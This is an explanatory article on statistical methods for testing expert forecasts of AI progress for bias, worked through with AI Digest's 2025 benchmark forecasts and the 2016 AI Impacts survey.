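# Testing expert forecasts of AI capabilities for bias

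## What an unbiased forecast of AI progress is

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 19 surveys that asked experts to forecast progress in artificial intelligence, the earliest from 1972. Those surveys asked for the year in which machines would match human abilities. More recent surveys also ask about test scores, company revenues and other outcomes a year or two ahead. Many of those dates have passed, so anyone can now check the forecasts against what happened.

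The website AI Digest ran one such survey around the start of 2025. One question was about Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. The best AI system at the time could solve 35% of them. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%. The outcome was 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

A single miss of 20 percentage points is weak evidence about the forecasters, since they may have reasoned well in a year that turned out to be surprising. Repeated misses in the same direction may suggest bias, but they don't necessarily prove it. Economists have studied what such errors show about their own forecasts since at least 1969, and most of the tools for testing forecasts for bias come from them.

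### Who the forecasters are

Four projects supply most of the expert forecasts considered here.

- AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys authors from leading AI conferences and journals, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.
- The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people, some of them specialists in subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, the others "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* recounts.
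- AI Digest's survey was open to anyone, and its 421 respondents came mainly through the site's newsletter and its posts on X.
- The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects monthly forecasts from 339 computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers, whom Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, chose by citations, top-rated papers, employer and similar marks of standing.

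"Expert" therefore means something different in each sample, and a bias in one group need not exist in the others. Of AI Digest's respondents, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years of it or less. Half of the respondents expected machines that beat humans at every task by 2030. The authors whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave even odds of such machines by 2047. Staff of the leading AI companies are scarce in some samples. They made up 18% of the people invited to LEAP but 8% of those who answered, a gap that Murphy and colleagues mostly closed by reweighting. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that such staff are probably under-represented in the 2024 AI Impacts survey too, which had a 10% response rate, because their employers publish less than they used to.

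### Three kinds of forecast and their errors

Write *f* for the forecast and *y* for the outcome. The forecast error is

e = y − f.

Most econometricians use this convention, though some papers reverse the sign. What a positive error means depends on the kind of forecast.

The Cybench question called for a score on a fixed date. Its error was 82 − 62 = +20 points, and a positive error means progress was faster than forecast. A question still open in autumn 2026 concerns the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. In spring 2026 the record at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. LEAP's median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

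Other questions are about **the date of a milestone**. LEAP's members also estimated when a system would reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more. The median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If a system reached that level in 2027, the errors would be −3, −1 and −10 years. For dates, a negative error means that the forecaster underestimated progress. The error can't be computed until the milestone happens, because until then we know only a lower limit on the date (statisticians call this censoring).

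The remaining kind of forecast is **a probability of an event by a date**. The outcome is 1 if the event happens by then and 0 if it does not. AI Digest's respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the errors were +0.40, +0.35 and +0.70. These three positive errors do not by themselves show bias, because if the stated probabilities were right and the events independent, all three ratings would still rise about 12% of the time (0.60 × 0.65 × 0.30). Deadlines also make near misses count as complete failures. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an event due by 7 July that arrives on 14 July.

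Some published figures look like probability forecasts but should not go into the same calculation. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. The tournament's participants had forecast the year in which it would happen. If someone waits until an event happens and then looks up the probability that forecasters gave it, the outcome is always 1, so the errors are positive even for an ideal forecaster. The figure should be compared with 50% instead. If it is the chance of a gold medal by that date, a good forecaster's figures would be above 50% as often as below it. By that standard 2.3% is still very low, but it is one event.

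Any estimate of bias in a forecast depends partly on how the question was asked. Someone who thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening by 2040 should also answer 2040 when asked for the year by which it is 50% likely. But Zhang and colleagues found that researchers asked to name a year for a given probability gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked to name a probability for a given year. The wording of the milestone matters even more. In Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the date for a 50% chance is 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation.

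### Unbiased and efficient

A forecaster is unbiased if the errors average zero over all the cases that he or she could have faced:

E[e] = 0.

The symbol E stands for the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An analyst can't observe this average and has to infer it from a handful of errors, all from the one history that took place.

Efficiency is a stricter standard. Let *I* be everything the forecaster knew at the time. The forecast is efficient if

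E[e | I] = 0,

that is, if the errors average zero whatever the forecaster knew. Someone whose errors are +10 in years that follow a new training method and −10 in equally many other years is unbiased. The forecasts are still inefficient, because the forecaster could have looked at the kind of year and removed every error. The implication runs the other way without trouble: errors that average zero in every state of knowledge also average zero overall.

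To test efficiency, an analyst picks a variable *h* that the forecaster knew, multiplies each error by it and checks whether the products average to zero. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, stress that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for efficiency. A forecaster can pass with one choice of *h* and fail with another.

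It is often hard to establish what a forecaster knew. AI Digest's respondents forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together reach annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey form gave them a starting value of $4.7 billion, based partly on an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI, with hindsight, puts OpenAI and Anthropic alone at about $6.4 billion by December 2024. Failing to use the newer number would be inefficient only if respondents could have found it. The low starting value also explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion.

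### Bias and other faults

In ordinary speech a biased forecaster is simply a bad one. The invented cases below separate bias from three other faults.

| Fault | Forecasts | Outcomes | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, with good accuracy | Scores of 48, 58, 68, 78 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | +2 |
| Inaccuracy, without bias | Scores of 30, 80, 50, 100 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0 |
| Overconfidence, without bias | Ten ranges of ±5 points, each said to be 80% certain | Four inside; three above and three below, by equal amounts | 0 |
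| Poor calibration, without bias | 60% for each of ten events, 40% for each of ten others | Eight of the first ten happen, two of the others | 0 |

The forecaster in the top row is biased but is the best choice, because a constant error of two points is easy to correct. Overconfidence means that the stated ranges are too narrow. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The forecaster in the last row is underconfident, because events given a 60% chance happen 80% of the time. Those forecasts are also inefficient, because the error can be predicted from the forecast.

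Bias also depends on which questions go into the average. In the 2022 tournament, both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Averaging the two subjects together partly cancels the errors and hides that each group appears to lean in opposite directions on them. Claims that forecasters are biased about AI and that they are biased about technology therefore need separate evidence.

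### Judging whether an average differs from zero

AI Digest's survey included four benchmarks scored in percentages. The errors were −7.1 points on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), +20 on Cybench, +12.6 on OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) and +0.7 on FrontierMath (hard mathematics). The average error was +6.6 points.

The standard error measures how far such an average would typically stray from the true one by luck. It equals the standard deviation of the errors (roughly their typical distance from their own mean, here 12.1 points) divided by the square root of the number of errors: 12.1 / √4 ≈ 6.0. A significance test gives the probability, called the p-value, that luck alone would produce an average at least this far from zero if the true mean error were zero (the null hypothesis). An average of 6.6 is 1.1 standard errors from zero, so the p-value is about 36%. By convention, researchers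 reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%.

Failing to reject the hypothesis of no bias does not show that the forecasters were unbiased. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true mean errors that the data do not reject at the 5% level, runs from about −13 to +26 points, so the four errors are compatible with no bias and with a large one. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, and that the outcomes are final. However, Epoch AI revised the OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, which doubled the error on that benchmark.

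A regression extends the same idea. It fits a line, y = a + b·x + u, using the intercept *a* and slope *b* that minimize the sum of the squared leftovers *u*. Without *x*, the fitted *a* is the average of *y*, so the test above is a regression of the forecast errors on a constant. If *y* is the forecast error and *x* is something the forecaster knew, a slope clearly different from zero is evidence of inefficiency. The standard test, the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, uses the outcome as *y* and the forecast as *x*. The slope can mislead if *x* is correlated with *u*, a problem called endogeneity.

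### Which number the forecaster reports

All of this assumes that the forecaster reports a mean. Most AI surveys collect or publish medians, and the errors of a correct median do not always average zero.

Suppose next year's time horizon is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4, 7 or 14 hours. The median is 4 and the mean is 6. A forecaster who knows these odds and reports the median will have errors (outcome minus forecast) of −2, −1, 0, +3 and +10, which average +2. An analyst who tests whether the mean error is zero would eventually conclude that the forecaster is biased, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

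If the logarithm of the outcome is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the mean outcome is the median times exp(σ²/2). For example, if the median is LEAP's 3.4 hours and the outcome has about a two-in-three chance of falling within a factor of two of it, then σ is about 0.69 and the mean is 4.3 hours. The outcome then exceeds a perfect median forecast by 0.9 hours on average. The average error is zero if errors are measured in logarithms.

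For other kinds of question, the distribution can be skewed the other way. If a forecaster predicts a score of 88%, the actual score can be at most 12 points higher but much further below, so the mean is probably below the median. Date forecasts have a long tail into the future, which makes the mean later than the median. If the forecaster assigns any probability to "never", the mean date is infinite, while the median can still be an ordinary year.

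Outcomes should fall above an unbiased median forecast as often as below it, so the right test counts how many fall on each side and ignores how far they fall from the forecast. The count can include AI Digest's fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, even though it uses a different scale. Outcomes were above the median forecast on four benchmarks and below it on one. Five fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time.

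It is often unclear whether people are forecasting their mean, their median or their mode, the single most likely value. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined nearly 4,000 answers to a New York Fed survey question about respondents' own future earnings. They could reject the hypotheses that people rationally reported their mean or their median, but not that they reported their mode. For the US Federal Reserve staff's GDP forecasts, they could reject the median and the mode but not the mean. An AI researcher who believes there is a 30% chance of a breakthrough might still forecast that the trend will continue, because that is the most likely path. The researcher would then be reporting a mode, as the survey respondents may have done. The errors (outcome minus forecast) would average above zero even though the researcher had not underestimated the chance of a breakthrough. LEAP reduces the ambiguity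 by asking explicitly for the 50th percentile, and often for the 25th and 75th as well.

### Forecasts that lean on purpose

A loss function assigns a penalty to each forecast error. The best forecast is the mean if the penalty grows with the square of the error, and the median if it grows in proportion to the error's size. Both penalties treat overestimates and underestimates alike, but real forecasters may not. Suppose each unit of underestimation carries a penalty of *a* and each unit of overestimation a penalty of *b*. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is then the value that the outcome will fall below with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). Two forecasters with identical beliefs can therefore have reason to report different numbers. A policy adviser who thinks being caught unprepared is three times as bad as raising a false alarm should report the 75th percentile. In the example of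 five time horizons, that is 7 hours, with an average error of −1. An academic who fears a reputation for hype three times as much as one for caution should report the 25th percentile, which is 3 hours, with an average error of +3.

The direction of bias can also change with circumstances. Higgins and Mishra (2012), in *State dependent asymmetric loss and the consensus forecast of real U.S. GDP*, let the loss function vary with the state of the economy. They found that uncertainty was associated with bias in one direction during expansions and in the opposite direction during contractions. This is consistent with forecasters deliberately shading their forecasts, but we could not distinguish shading from a mistaken belief just by testing whether the average error is zero.

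Paying forecasters for accuracy can weaken the motive to shade forecasts. LEAP ties rewards to proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect the best score when they state what they believe. Murphy and colleagues note that the earlier AI Impacts surveys paid people the same amount regardless of accuracy. A few dollars may not outweigh concern for a professional reputation, so shading remains a possible explanation even in LEAP.

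## Tests that compare forecasts with outcomes

Forecast errors can average zero because they cancel out, for example when forecasts are too low for hard benchmarks and too high for easy ones. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, proposed a regression that detects both this pattern and a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low.

### The mean-error test and the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression

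The mean-error test computes a statistic called t by dividing the average error by its standard error, as in the earlier calculation for AI Digest's four benchmarks.

For the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, the analyst plots each outcome against its forecast and fits the line

y = α + βf + ε.

Here α is the intercept, β is the slope and ε is the error term. If outcomes match the forecasts on average, for both high and low forecasts, then α = 0 and β = 1. Testing these two values jointly takes three steps.

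1. Add up the squared forecast errors. Call the total S₀.
2. Fit the line by least squares and add up the squared distances between the outcomes and the line. Call this total S₁. It can't exceed S₀, because the fitted line is free to take any intercept and slope.
3. Compute F = [(S₀ − S₁)/2] ÷ [S₁/(n − 2)], where n is the number of forecasts. Reject the hypothesis if F is above the level that luck alone would exceed 5% of the time.

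Different combinations of α and β correspond to different mistakes. The outcomes in this invented example are averages.

| α | β | Outcomes after forecasts of 20 and 80 | The forecaster's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 and 80 | None that the regression can detect |
| 10 | 1 | 30 and 90 | Underestimates everything by 10 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 24 and 96 | Underestimates everything in proportion |
| 25 | 0.5 | 35 and 65 | Exaggerates differences: low forecasts are too low, high ones too high |
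| −25 | 1.5 | 5 and 95 | Understates differences: low forecasts are too high, high ones too low |
| 50 | 0 | 50 and 50 | Forecasts differences that have nothing to do with the outcomes |

A forecaster can fail the joint test and still be unbiased. Averaging both sides of the regression gives

E[e] = α + (β − 1)·E[f].

A regression of outcomes on forecasts can be used to test jointly whether the intercept α is 0 and the slope β is 1. If both hold, the mean error is zero, but it is also zero whenever α = (1 − β)·E[f], where E[f] is the mean forecast. For example, if α = 25, β = 0.5 and the forecasts average 50, the outcomes also average 50. Holden and Peel (1990), in *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts*, therefore call the joint condition sufficient but not necessary for unbiasedness. A rejection may mean that the forecasts are biased, inefficient or both, so Mincer and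 Zarnowitz advised testing the mean error and the slope separately after a rejection.

They also split the average squared error into three parts:

average squared error = (mean error)² + (1 − β)²·var(f) + var(ε).

The first part comes from bias and the second from a wrong slope. The third would remain even if someone corrected both.

The forecast belongs on the right-hand side of the regression because it is made before the outcome is known. Regressing forecasts on outcomes instead makes good forecasters look timid, as does checking what probabilities they gave to events that ended up happening. If an ideal forecaster says 50 whenever the outcome is equally likely to be 40 or 60, the forecast will be too low every time the outcome is 60 and too high every time it is 40.

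### What the AI Digest survey found

AI Digest's survey produced one of the few sets of AI forecasts that share a deadline and have known results. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Respondents chose to take part, some perhaps because well-known AI researchers had shared their own forecasts. All questions were optional, and between 317 and 380 people answered each question discussed below. The group forecast is the median of the respondents' own median forecasts (Eli Lifland, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*).

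| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 33 | 25.9 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 27 | 47 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 35.5 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 38 | 38.7 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $11.3 billion | $25.7 billion |

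The starting scores predate OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model midway through the survey. RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning research problems, each scored so that the code supplied at the start gets 0 and a strong expert solution gets 1.

Some of these figures are uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems. The Cybench result is 32 correct answers out of 39, not 40, because Anthropic left out one task, according to Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey's ranking. Respondents also read an outdated Cybench record of 35%, because the organisers didn't know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have forecast 72% and halved their largest error.

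Respondents' written explanations suggest another reason the Cybench forecast was off. Many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity test for fear of scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that companies were optimising their models for the benchmark and that scores climb quickly once they start to rise. Epoch AI considers those arguments broadly right and is puzzled that the score didn't end up closer to 90%.

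Revenue was the largest surprise, at 1.9 times the forecast. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the result, but only 58% did for revenue. Epoch AI checked whether people had confused annualised revenue (the latest month times twelve) with the total for the year. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly used the annualised figure, two clearly used the yearly total, and the rest were unclear. Cotra's revenue forecast of about $17 billion was also too low, although she had been too optimistic on almost every benchmark.

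A forecast made a few months later in the scenario *AI 2027* was closer. It had OpenAI alone reaching $18 billion, and the company reached about $20 billion, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. But respondents overestimated at least one outcome outside the benchmarks. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

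### The two tests on four benchmarks

The single revenue question gives only one error, too few for either test. RE-Bench has its own scale, so its error can't be averaged with the percentage errors. The remaining four benchmarks are scored in percentages, and their mean error of +6.6 points gave a t-statistic of about 1.1.

The fitted Mincer–Zarnowitz line is

y = 19.4 + 0.80·f.

The standard errors are 26.5 for the intercept and 0.41 for the slope, so the slope is half a standard error from 1. For the joint test, S₀ is 609.7 and S₁ is 389.2, which makes F about 0.57. If the forecasts were unbiased and efficient, F would be larger than this by chance about 64% of the time. The mean error accounts for 28% of the average squared error, the slope for 8%, and scatter around the line for 64%.

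These results are very weak evidence about the respondents, because hardly any forecaster could fail the test. With four data points and two fitted parameters, an analyst could reject β = 1 at the 5% level only if the estimated slope were below −0.8 or above 2.8. Someone whose forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes would usually pass. With errors this scattered, an analyst would need almost 30 independent benchmarks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true bias of 6.6 points. In *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Zarnowitz (1992) generally left out economists who had answered fewer than 12 of the 42 quarterly surveys he studied.

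The result also depends heavily on how the line is fitted. Least squares is the right method for forecasts of a mean, but the survey reports medians. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle, 2023) bases its tests on a version of the regression for medians and other quantiles. For a median, the analyst chooses the line that minimises the sum of absolute, not squared, distances and again tests whether α = 0 and β = 1. On the four benchmarks this line is y = 54.8 + 0.30·f, whereas least squares gave a slope of 0.80 on the same data.

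Mincer and Zarnowitz suggested using the fitted line to correct later forecasts. On the least-squares line, a forecast of 60% would become 67%. Webb (1987), in *The Irrelevance of Tests for Bias in Series of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tried this on inflation forecasts from Wharton Econometrics. Over 1970–84 the slope was 0.60, and the joint test rejected the hypothesis of no bias. Webb then corrected 32 of the forecasts, each time using only data from earlier quarters, and the corrected forecasts were slightly less accurate than the originals. Forecasts can therefore look biased in hindsight even if the data available at the time could not have been used to improve them in this way.

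### Levels and gains

Much of the 0.80 slope comes from the starting scores. All respondents could see that AI systems already solved 55% of SWE-bench Verified and only 2% of FrontierMath, so they could forecast a higher final score for SWE-bench without any insight into AI progress.

Adding the survey's average forecast gain, 33.4 points, to every starting score would have produced forecasts of about 88, 68, 58 and 35, and a slope of 0.78. These forecasts would have been slightly more accurate than the survey's, with a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 11.0 points against 12.3. The respondents therefore showed no skill at predicting which of the four benchmark scores would rise most, though with so few benchmarks this could be bad luck.

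To remove this advantage, an analyst can subtract the starting score *b* from both sides and regress the actual gain on the forecast gain:

y − b = α + β(f − b) + ε.

Each forecast error stays the same because the starting score cancels out, so the mean error is still +6.6 points. But the slope falls to −0.4, with a standard error of 1.5. Respondents expected the smallest gain on Cybench, which had the second-largest actual gain. The standard error is large partly because the forecast gains were all between 27 and 38 points, which leaves little variation for estimating a slope. Noise in the forecasts would also pull the slope towards zero.

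The negative slope also depends on which starting scores are used. Epoch AI also lists OpenAI's announced scores for o3: 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. With those as the starting scores, the slope becomes +2.0 (standard error 0.6). If the starting score for Cybench also rises to 45%, the slope is +1.5 (standard error 0.8). None of these slopes differs significantly from 1. There are also reasons to doubt the o3 scores. Binksmith and colleagues excluded the SWE-bench score because o3 had five attempts at each problem, and Epoch AI's own best FrontierMath score for o3 was about 19%.

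Mincer and Zarnowitz found a similar gap between levels and changes in forecasts for 1953–63. Three sets of forecasts of US gross national product had slopes of 0.93 to 0.96 for the level and 0.68 to 0.77 for the annual change. For consumer spending, two sets had slopes of about 0.93 and 0.94 for the level and 0.50 and 0.53 for the change. The rough level is easy to forecast when an economy grows every year, just as a rough benchmark score is easy to forecast when the starting score is high.

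Good forecasters can also fail a test that uses the level of a series rather than its growth. If each value in a long-running series, such as METR's time horizon, equals the previous value plus a random step, the best forecast is the latest value. Webb tested that forecast on 1,000 simulated series of this kind, each with 100 values. At the 5% significance level, the joint test should have rejected the forecast about 50 times, but it did so 189 times because its usual critical values assume data that stay around a fixed average, which these series don't. Zarnowitz avoided the problem for national output, prices and other series with strong trends by testing forecasts of their percentage growth. The same approach suits AI revenue and time horizons, which have grown by multiples.

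### Scores near a ceiling

Because a benchmark score can't exceed 100%, the slope can fall below 1 even when a forecaster errs in the same direction on every benchmark. Suppose the forecaster always underestimates the odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a factor of 2.7. Forecasts of 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% then correspond to outcomes of 40%, 73%, 92% and 98%. The errors shrink from 20 points or more to 3 only because scores near 100% can't rise much further. The fitted slope is 0.76, and an analyst might conclude that the forecaster exaggerates differences between benchmarks.

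The logit transformation removes the bend. For a score p, written as a fraction, it is

logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)].

Equal steps on this scale multiply the odds by the same factor, so going from 90% to 95% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 60%. In the invented example, every error becomes +1 and the slope becomes exactly 1.

For the four real benchmarks, the average error in logits is +0.27 (standard error 0.34) and the slope is 0.65 (standard error 0.41). Converting to logits moves the slope further from 1, so the ceiling does not explain why it was below 1. The slope moves because SWE-bench Verified's error is relatively larger in logits. In percentage points, its error of −7.1 was smaller than OSWorld's +12.6, but in logits the two are almost the same size, at −0.55 and +0.57.

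The practical ceiling may also be below 100%. Together, all the models that Epoch AI had run on SWE-bench Verified had solved 87% of its problems. If the true maximum were 90%, an analyst would divide the scores by 0.9 before taking logits, and the SWE-bench error would grow from −0.55 to −1.6. Epoch AI estimates the ceiling for RE-Bench at 1.82, and some respondents forecast scores above that, apparently without considering that there was a maximum.

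The logit transformation suits median forecasts better than mean forecasts. The median score is still the median after the transformation, but the logit of the mean score is generally not the mean of the logits. Even when a median forecast is correct, its errors in logits average zero only if the possible outcomes have the same mean and median on the logit scale.

### When the forecast is a probability

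The regression also works for yes-or-no events, with outcomes coded as 1 or 0. If α = 0 and β = 1, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time on average, and the same holds for other probabilities. Statisticians call this autocalibration, meaning that the forecast is right given only the information in the forecast itself. In *Theoretical Guidelines for a Partially Informed Forecast Examiner*, Tsyplakov (2015) argues for a standard of this kind when the examiner has only part of the forecaster's information.

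For the underconfident forecaster described earlier, events given 60% happened 80% of the time and events given 40% happened 20% of the time, so the line is y = −1 + 3f. The slope of 3 shows that the forecasts should have been much further from 50%. An overconfident forecaster has a slope below 1. If events given 90% happen 70% of the time, and events given 10% happen 30% of the time, the line is y = 0.25 + 0.5f.

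The F test can mislead when the sample is small. All three of AI Digest's resolved questions about OpenAI's risk ratings had the answer yes. A line with α = 1 and β = 0 fits those outcomes perfectly, so S₁ is zero and F is infinite. An analyst who trusted the formula would therefore reject the forecasts with complete certainty, based on only three events.

A safer version of the mean-error test uses the variance implied by each forecast, which is f(1 − f) for an event with forecast probability f. The analyst divides the sum of the errors by the square root of the sum of these variances. If three events forecast at 60%, 65% and 30% all happen, the result is 1.45/0.82 ≈ 1.8, and the normal distribution gives a p-value of about 8%. With so few events, the analyst can easily calculate the p-value exactly. If the events are independent, the probability that all three happen is 11.7% and the probability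 that none happen is 9.8%. These are the only outcomes at least as far from the expected number of events as the one observed, so the correct p-value is 21.5%.

Even the number of events is debatable. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system, but it counts as a yes in the final results. This question had the lowest forecast of the three. Without it, two events remain, which would both happen 39% of the time.

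### Forecasts with overlapping horizons

Repeating a survey provides more forecast errors to test, but they may not be independent. Suppose experts forecast a benchmark score two years ahead every January. An unexpected advance in 2025 affects the errors of both the January 2024 forecast for the end of 2025 and the January 2025 forecast for the end of 2026. If the surprises in different years are independent and equally variable, errors from consecutive surveys have a correlation of 0.5. The experts could not have prevented this, because they made the second forecast before they could learn the first error. Correlated errors are therefore evidence of inefficiency only if the experts knew the earlier error when they made the later forecast.

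The overlap still makes the ordinary standard error too small. In a long series of two-year forecasts made annually, the true standard error of the mean error is about √2 times the ordinary one, so a test meant to reject 5% of unbiased forecasters would reject about 17%. The problem is much worse for monthly forecasts with a one-year horizon, because neighbouring errors share eleven months out of twelve. The ordinary standard error is then too small by a factor of about 3.5, and the test would reject 57% of unbiased forecasters. Ten years of such forecasts produce 120 errors, which together contain about as much information as ten independent ones.

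One remedy is to split long forecasts into steps. Someone who forecasts scores of 50% for the end of 2026 and 70% for the end of 2027 has implicitly forecast a gain of 20 percentage points during 2027. Zarnowitz used this method to split forecasts several quarters ahead into forecasts of single quarters that did not overlap. If a development sped up progress for several years, the errors would still be correlated.

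Fosten and colleagues keep the overlapping forecasts and test several horizons together. They use a block bootstrap to estimate how large a test statistic chance could produce. They cut the historical record into blocks of consecutive dates, draw blocks at random to build many artificial records, and calculate how much the statistic varies among them. Each block keeps neighbouring errors together, which preserves most of their correlation. The method needs a record long enough to cut into many blocks, but AI Digest's survey has only one completed year, and the results of its second, for the end of 2026, are not yet available.

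## Milestones that have not happened yet

AI Digest's questions shared one deadline, so every benchmark forecast had a result soon after the end of 2025. Surveys about when milestones will happen rarely produce such complete results, because some milestones arrive within a few years and others take decades. An analyst who scores only the forecasts for milestones that have already happened will misjudge the forecasters.

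Suppose a forecaster predicts in 2020 that five milestones will each arrive in 2026, and they arrive in 2022, 2024, 2026, 2028 and 2030. The errors (outcome minus forecast) are −4, −2, 0, +2 and +4 years, so the average error is zero. Someone who checks in 2027 can count only the first three milestones and gets an average error of −2 years.

| Checked at the end of | Milestones achieved | Their average error |
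|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | −4 years |
| 2024 | 2 | −3 years |
| 2026 | 3 | −2 years |
| 2028 | 4 | −1 year |
| 2030 | 5 | 0 |

Until the last milestone arrives, the negative averages make the forecaster look too pessimistic about progress, because they include the early arrivals but not yet the late ones. Waiting for every milestone to arrive removes this bias, but it can take half a century.

### Two ways to keep the missing milestones

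The simpler fix is to pick a date T and check whether each milestone had happened by then. Each forecast becomes a probability with a known outcome, so no milestone drops out. If the forecaster in the example thought the five arrival dates were equally likely for each milestone, they gave each one a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2024. Two of the five milestones did, so the average error is zero. The analyst has to choose T without regard to the results, because forecasters look pessimistic if T falls just after a breakthrough and optimistic if it falls just before.

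The other fix is a survival model, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The model uses the full waiting time for each milestone that has happened and treats the wait so far as a minimum for each one that has not.

For example, suppose ten milestones each have the same constant chance of happening every year. After five years, four have happened, with waits of 1, 2, 3 and 4 years, an average of 2.5 years. The waits for all ten add up to 40 years so far (10 for the four that happened and 30 for the other six). Dividing 40 years by the four milestones that happened gives an estimated average wait of ten years, four times the figure from the achieved milestones alone.

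To test for bias, the analyst multiplies all the forecast waiting times by a common factor *k* and finds the *k* that best fits the record. Forecasters were too pessimistic about progress if *k* is clearly below 1, and too optimistic if it is clearly above 1. The result depends on the assumed shape of the distribution and on the assumption that every milestone will eventually happen.

### Scoring the 2016 survey

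AI Impacts' first survey is old enough for its forecasts to be scored. It asked researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and beating the best players of the video game StarCraft. Respondents gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Each participant received a random subset of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), so the answers for different tasks come from partly different groups of people.

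*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Patrick Levermore, 2023) compared the median answers with what AI systems had publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Levermore used the probabilities for five and a half years because a feasible task could still take a lab a year to complete. The experts had expected AI to achieve about nine of the tasks, and Levermore judged that it had achieved ten.

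Levermore also gave the forecasts a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. To test for bias, Levermore recalculated the score as if every forecast had been later or earlier by a factor of 1.5, and both changes made the score worse.

Two sets of these scores have been published. The edition of 1 March 2023, which is still on AI Impacts' blog, gives 0.19 for the forecasts as stated, 0.26 for later ones and 0.27 for earlier ones. Two days later Levermore reversed two verdicts, changing StarCraft to not achieved and explaining the moves in a computer game to achieved. The total stayed at ten, but the experts' score got worse because they had thought StarCraft much more likely than the other milestone. Levermore's revised edition gives the current scores of 0.21 for the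 forecasts as stated, 0.26 for later ones and 0.29 for earlier ones, although one passage still has 0.27 for the later forecasts.

Levermore rounded most probabilities down to the nearest of the three for which respondents had given a year. A task with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten therefore counted as 10% between those years. Levermore noted that it would be better to estimate the probabilities in between. The table uses such estimates, assuming that the probability rises at a constant rate between the stated years.

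| Forecast waiting times | Expected number achieved | Levermore's Brier score | Brier score without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 4.9 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| As stated | 9.2 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 15.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

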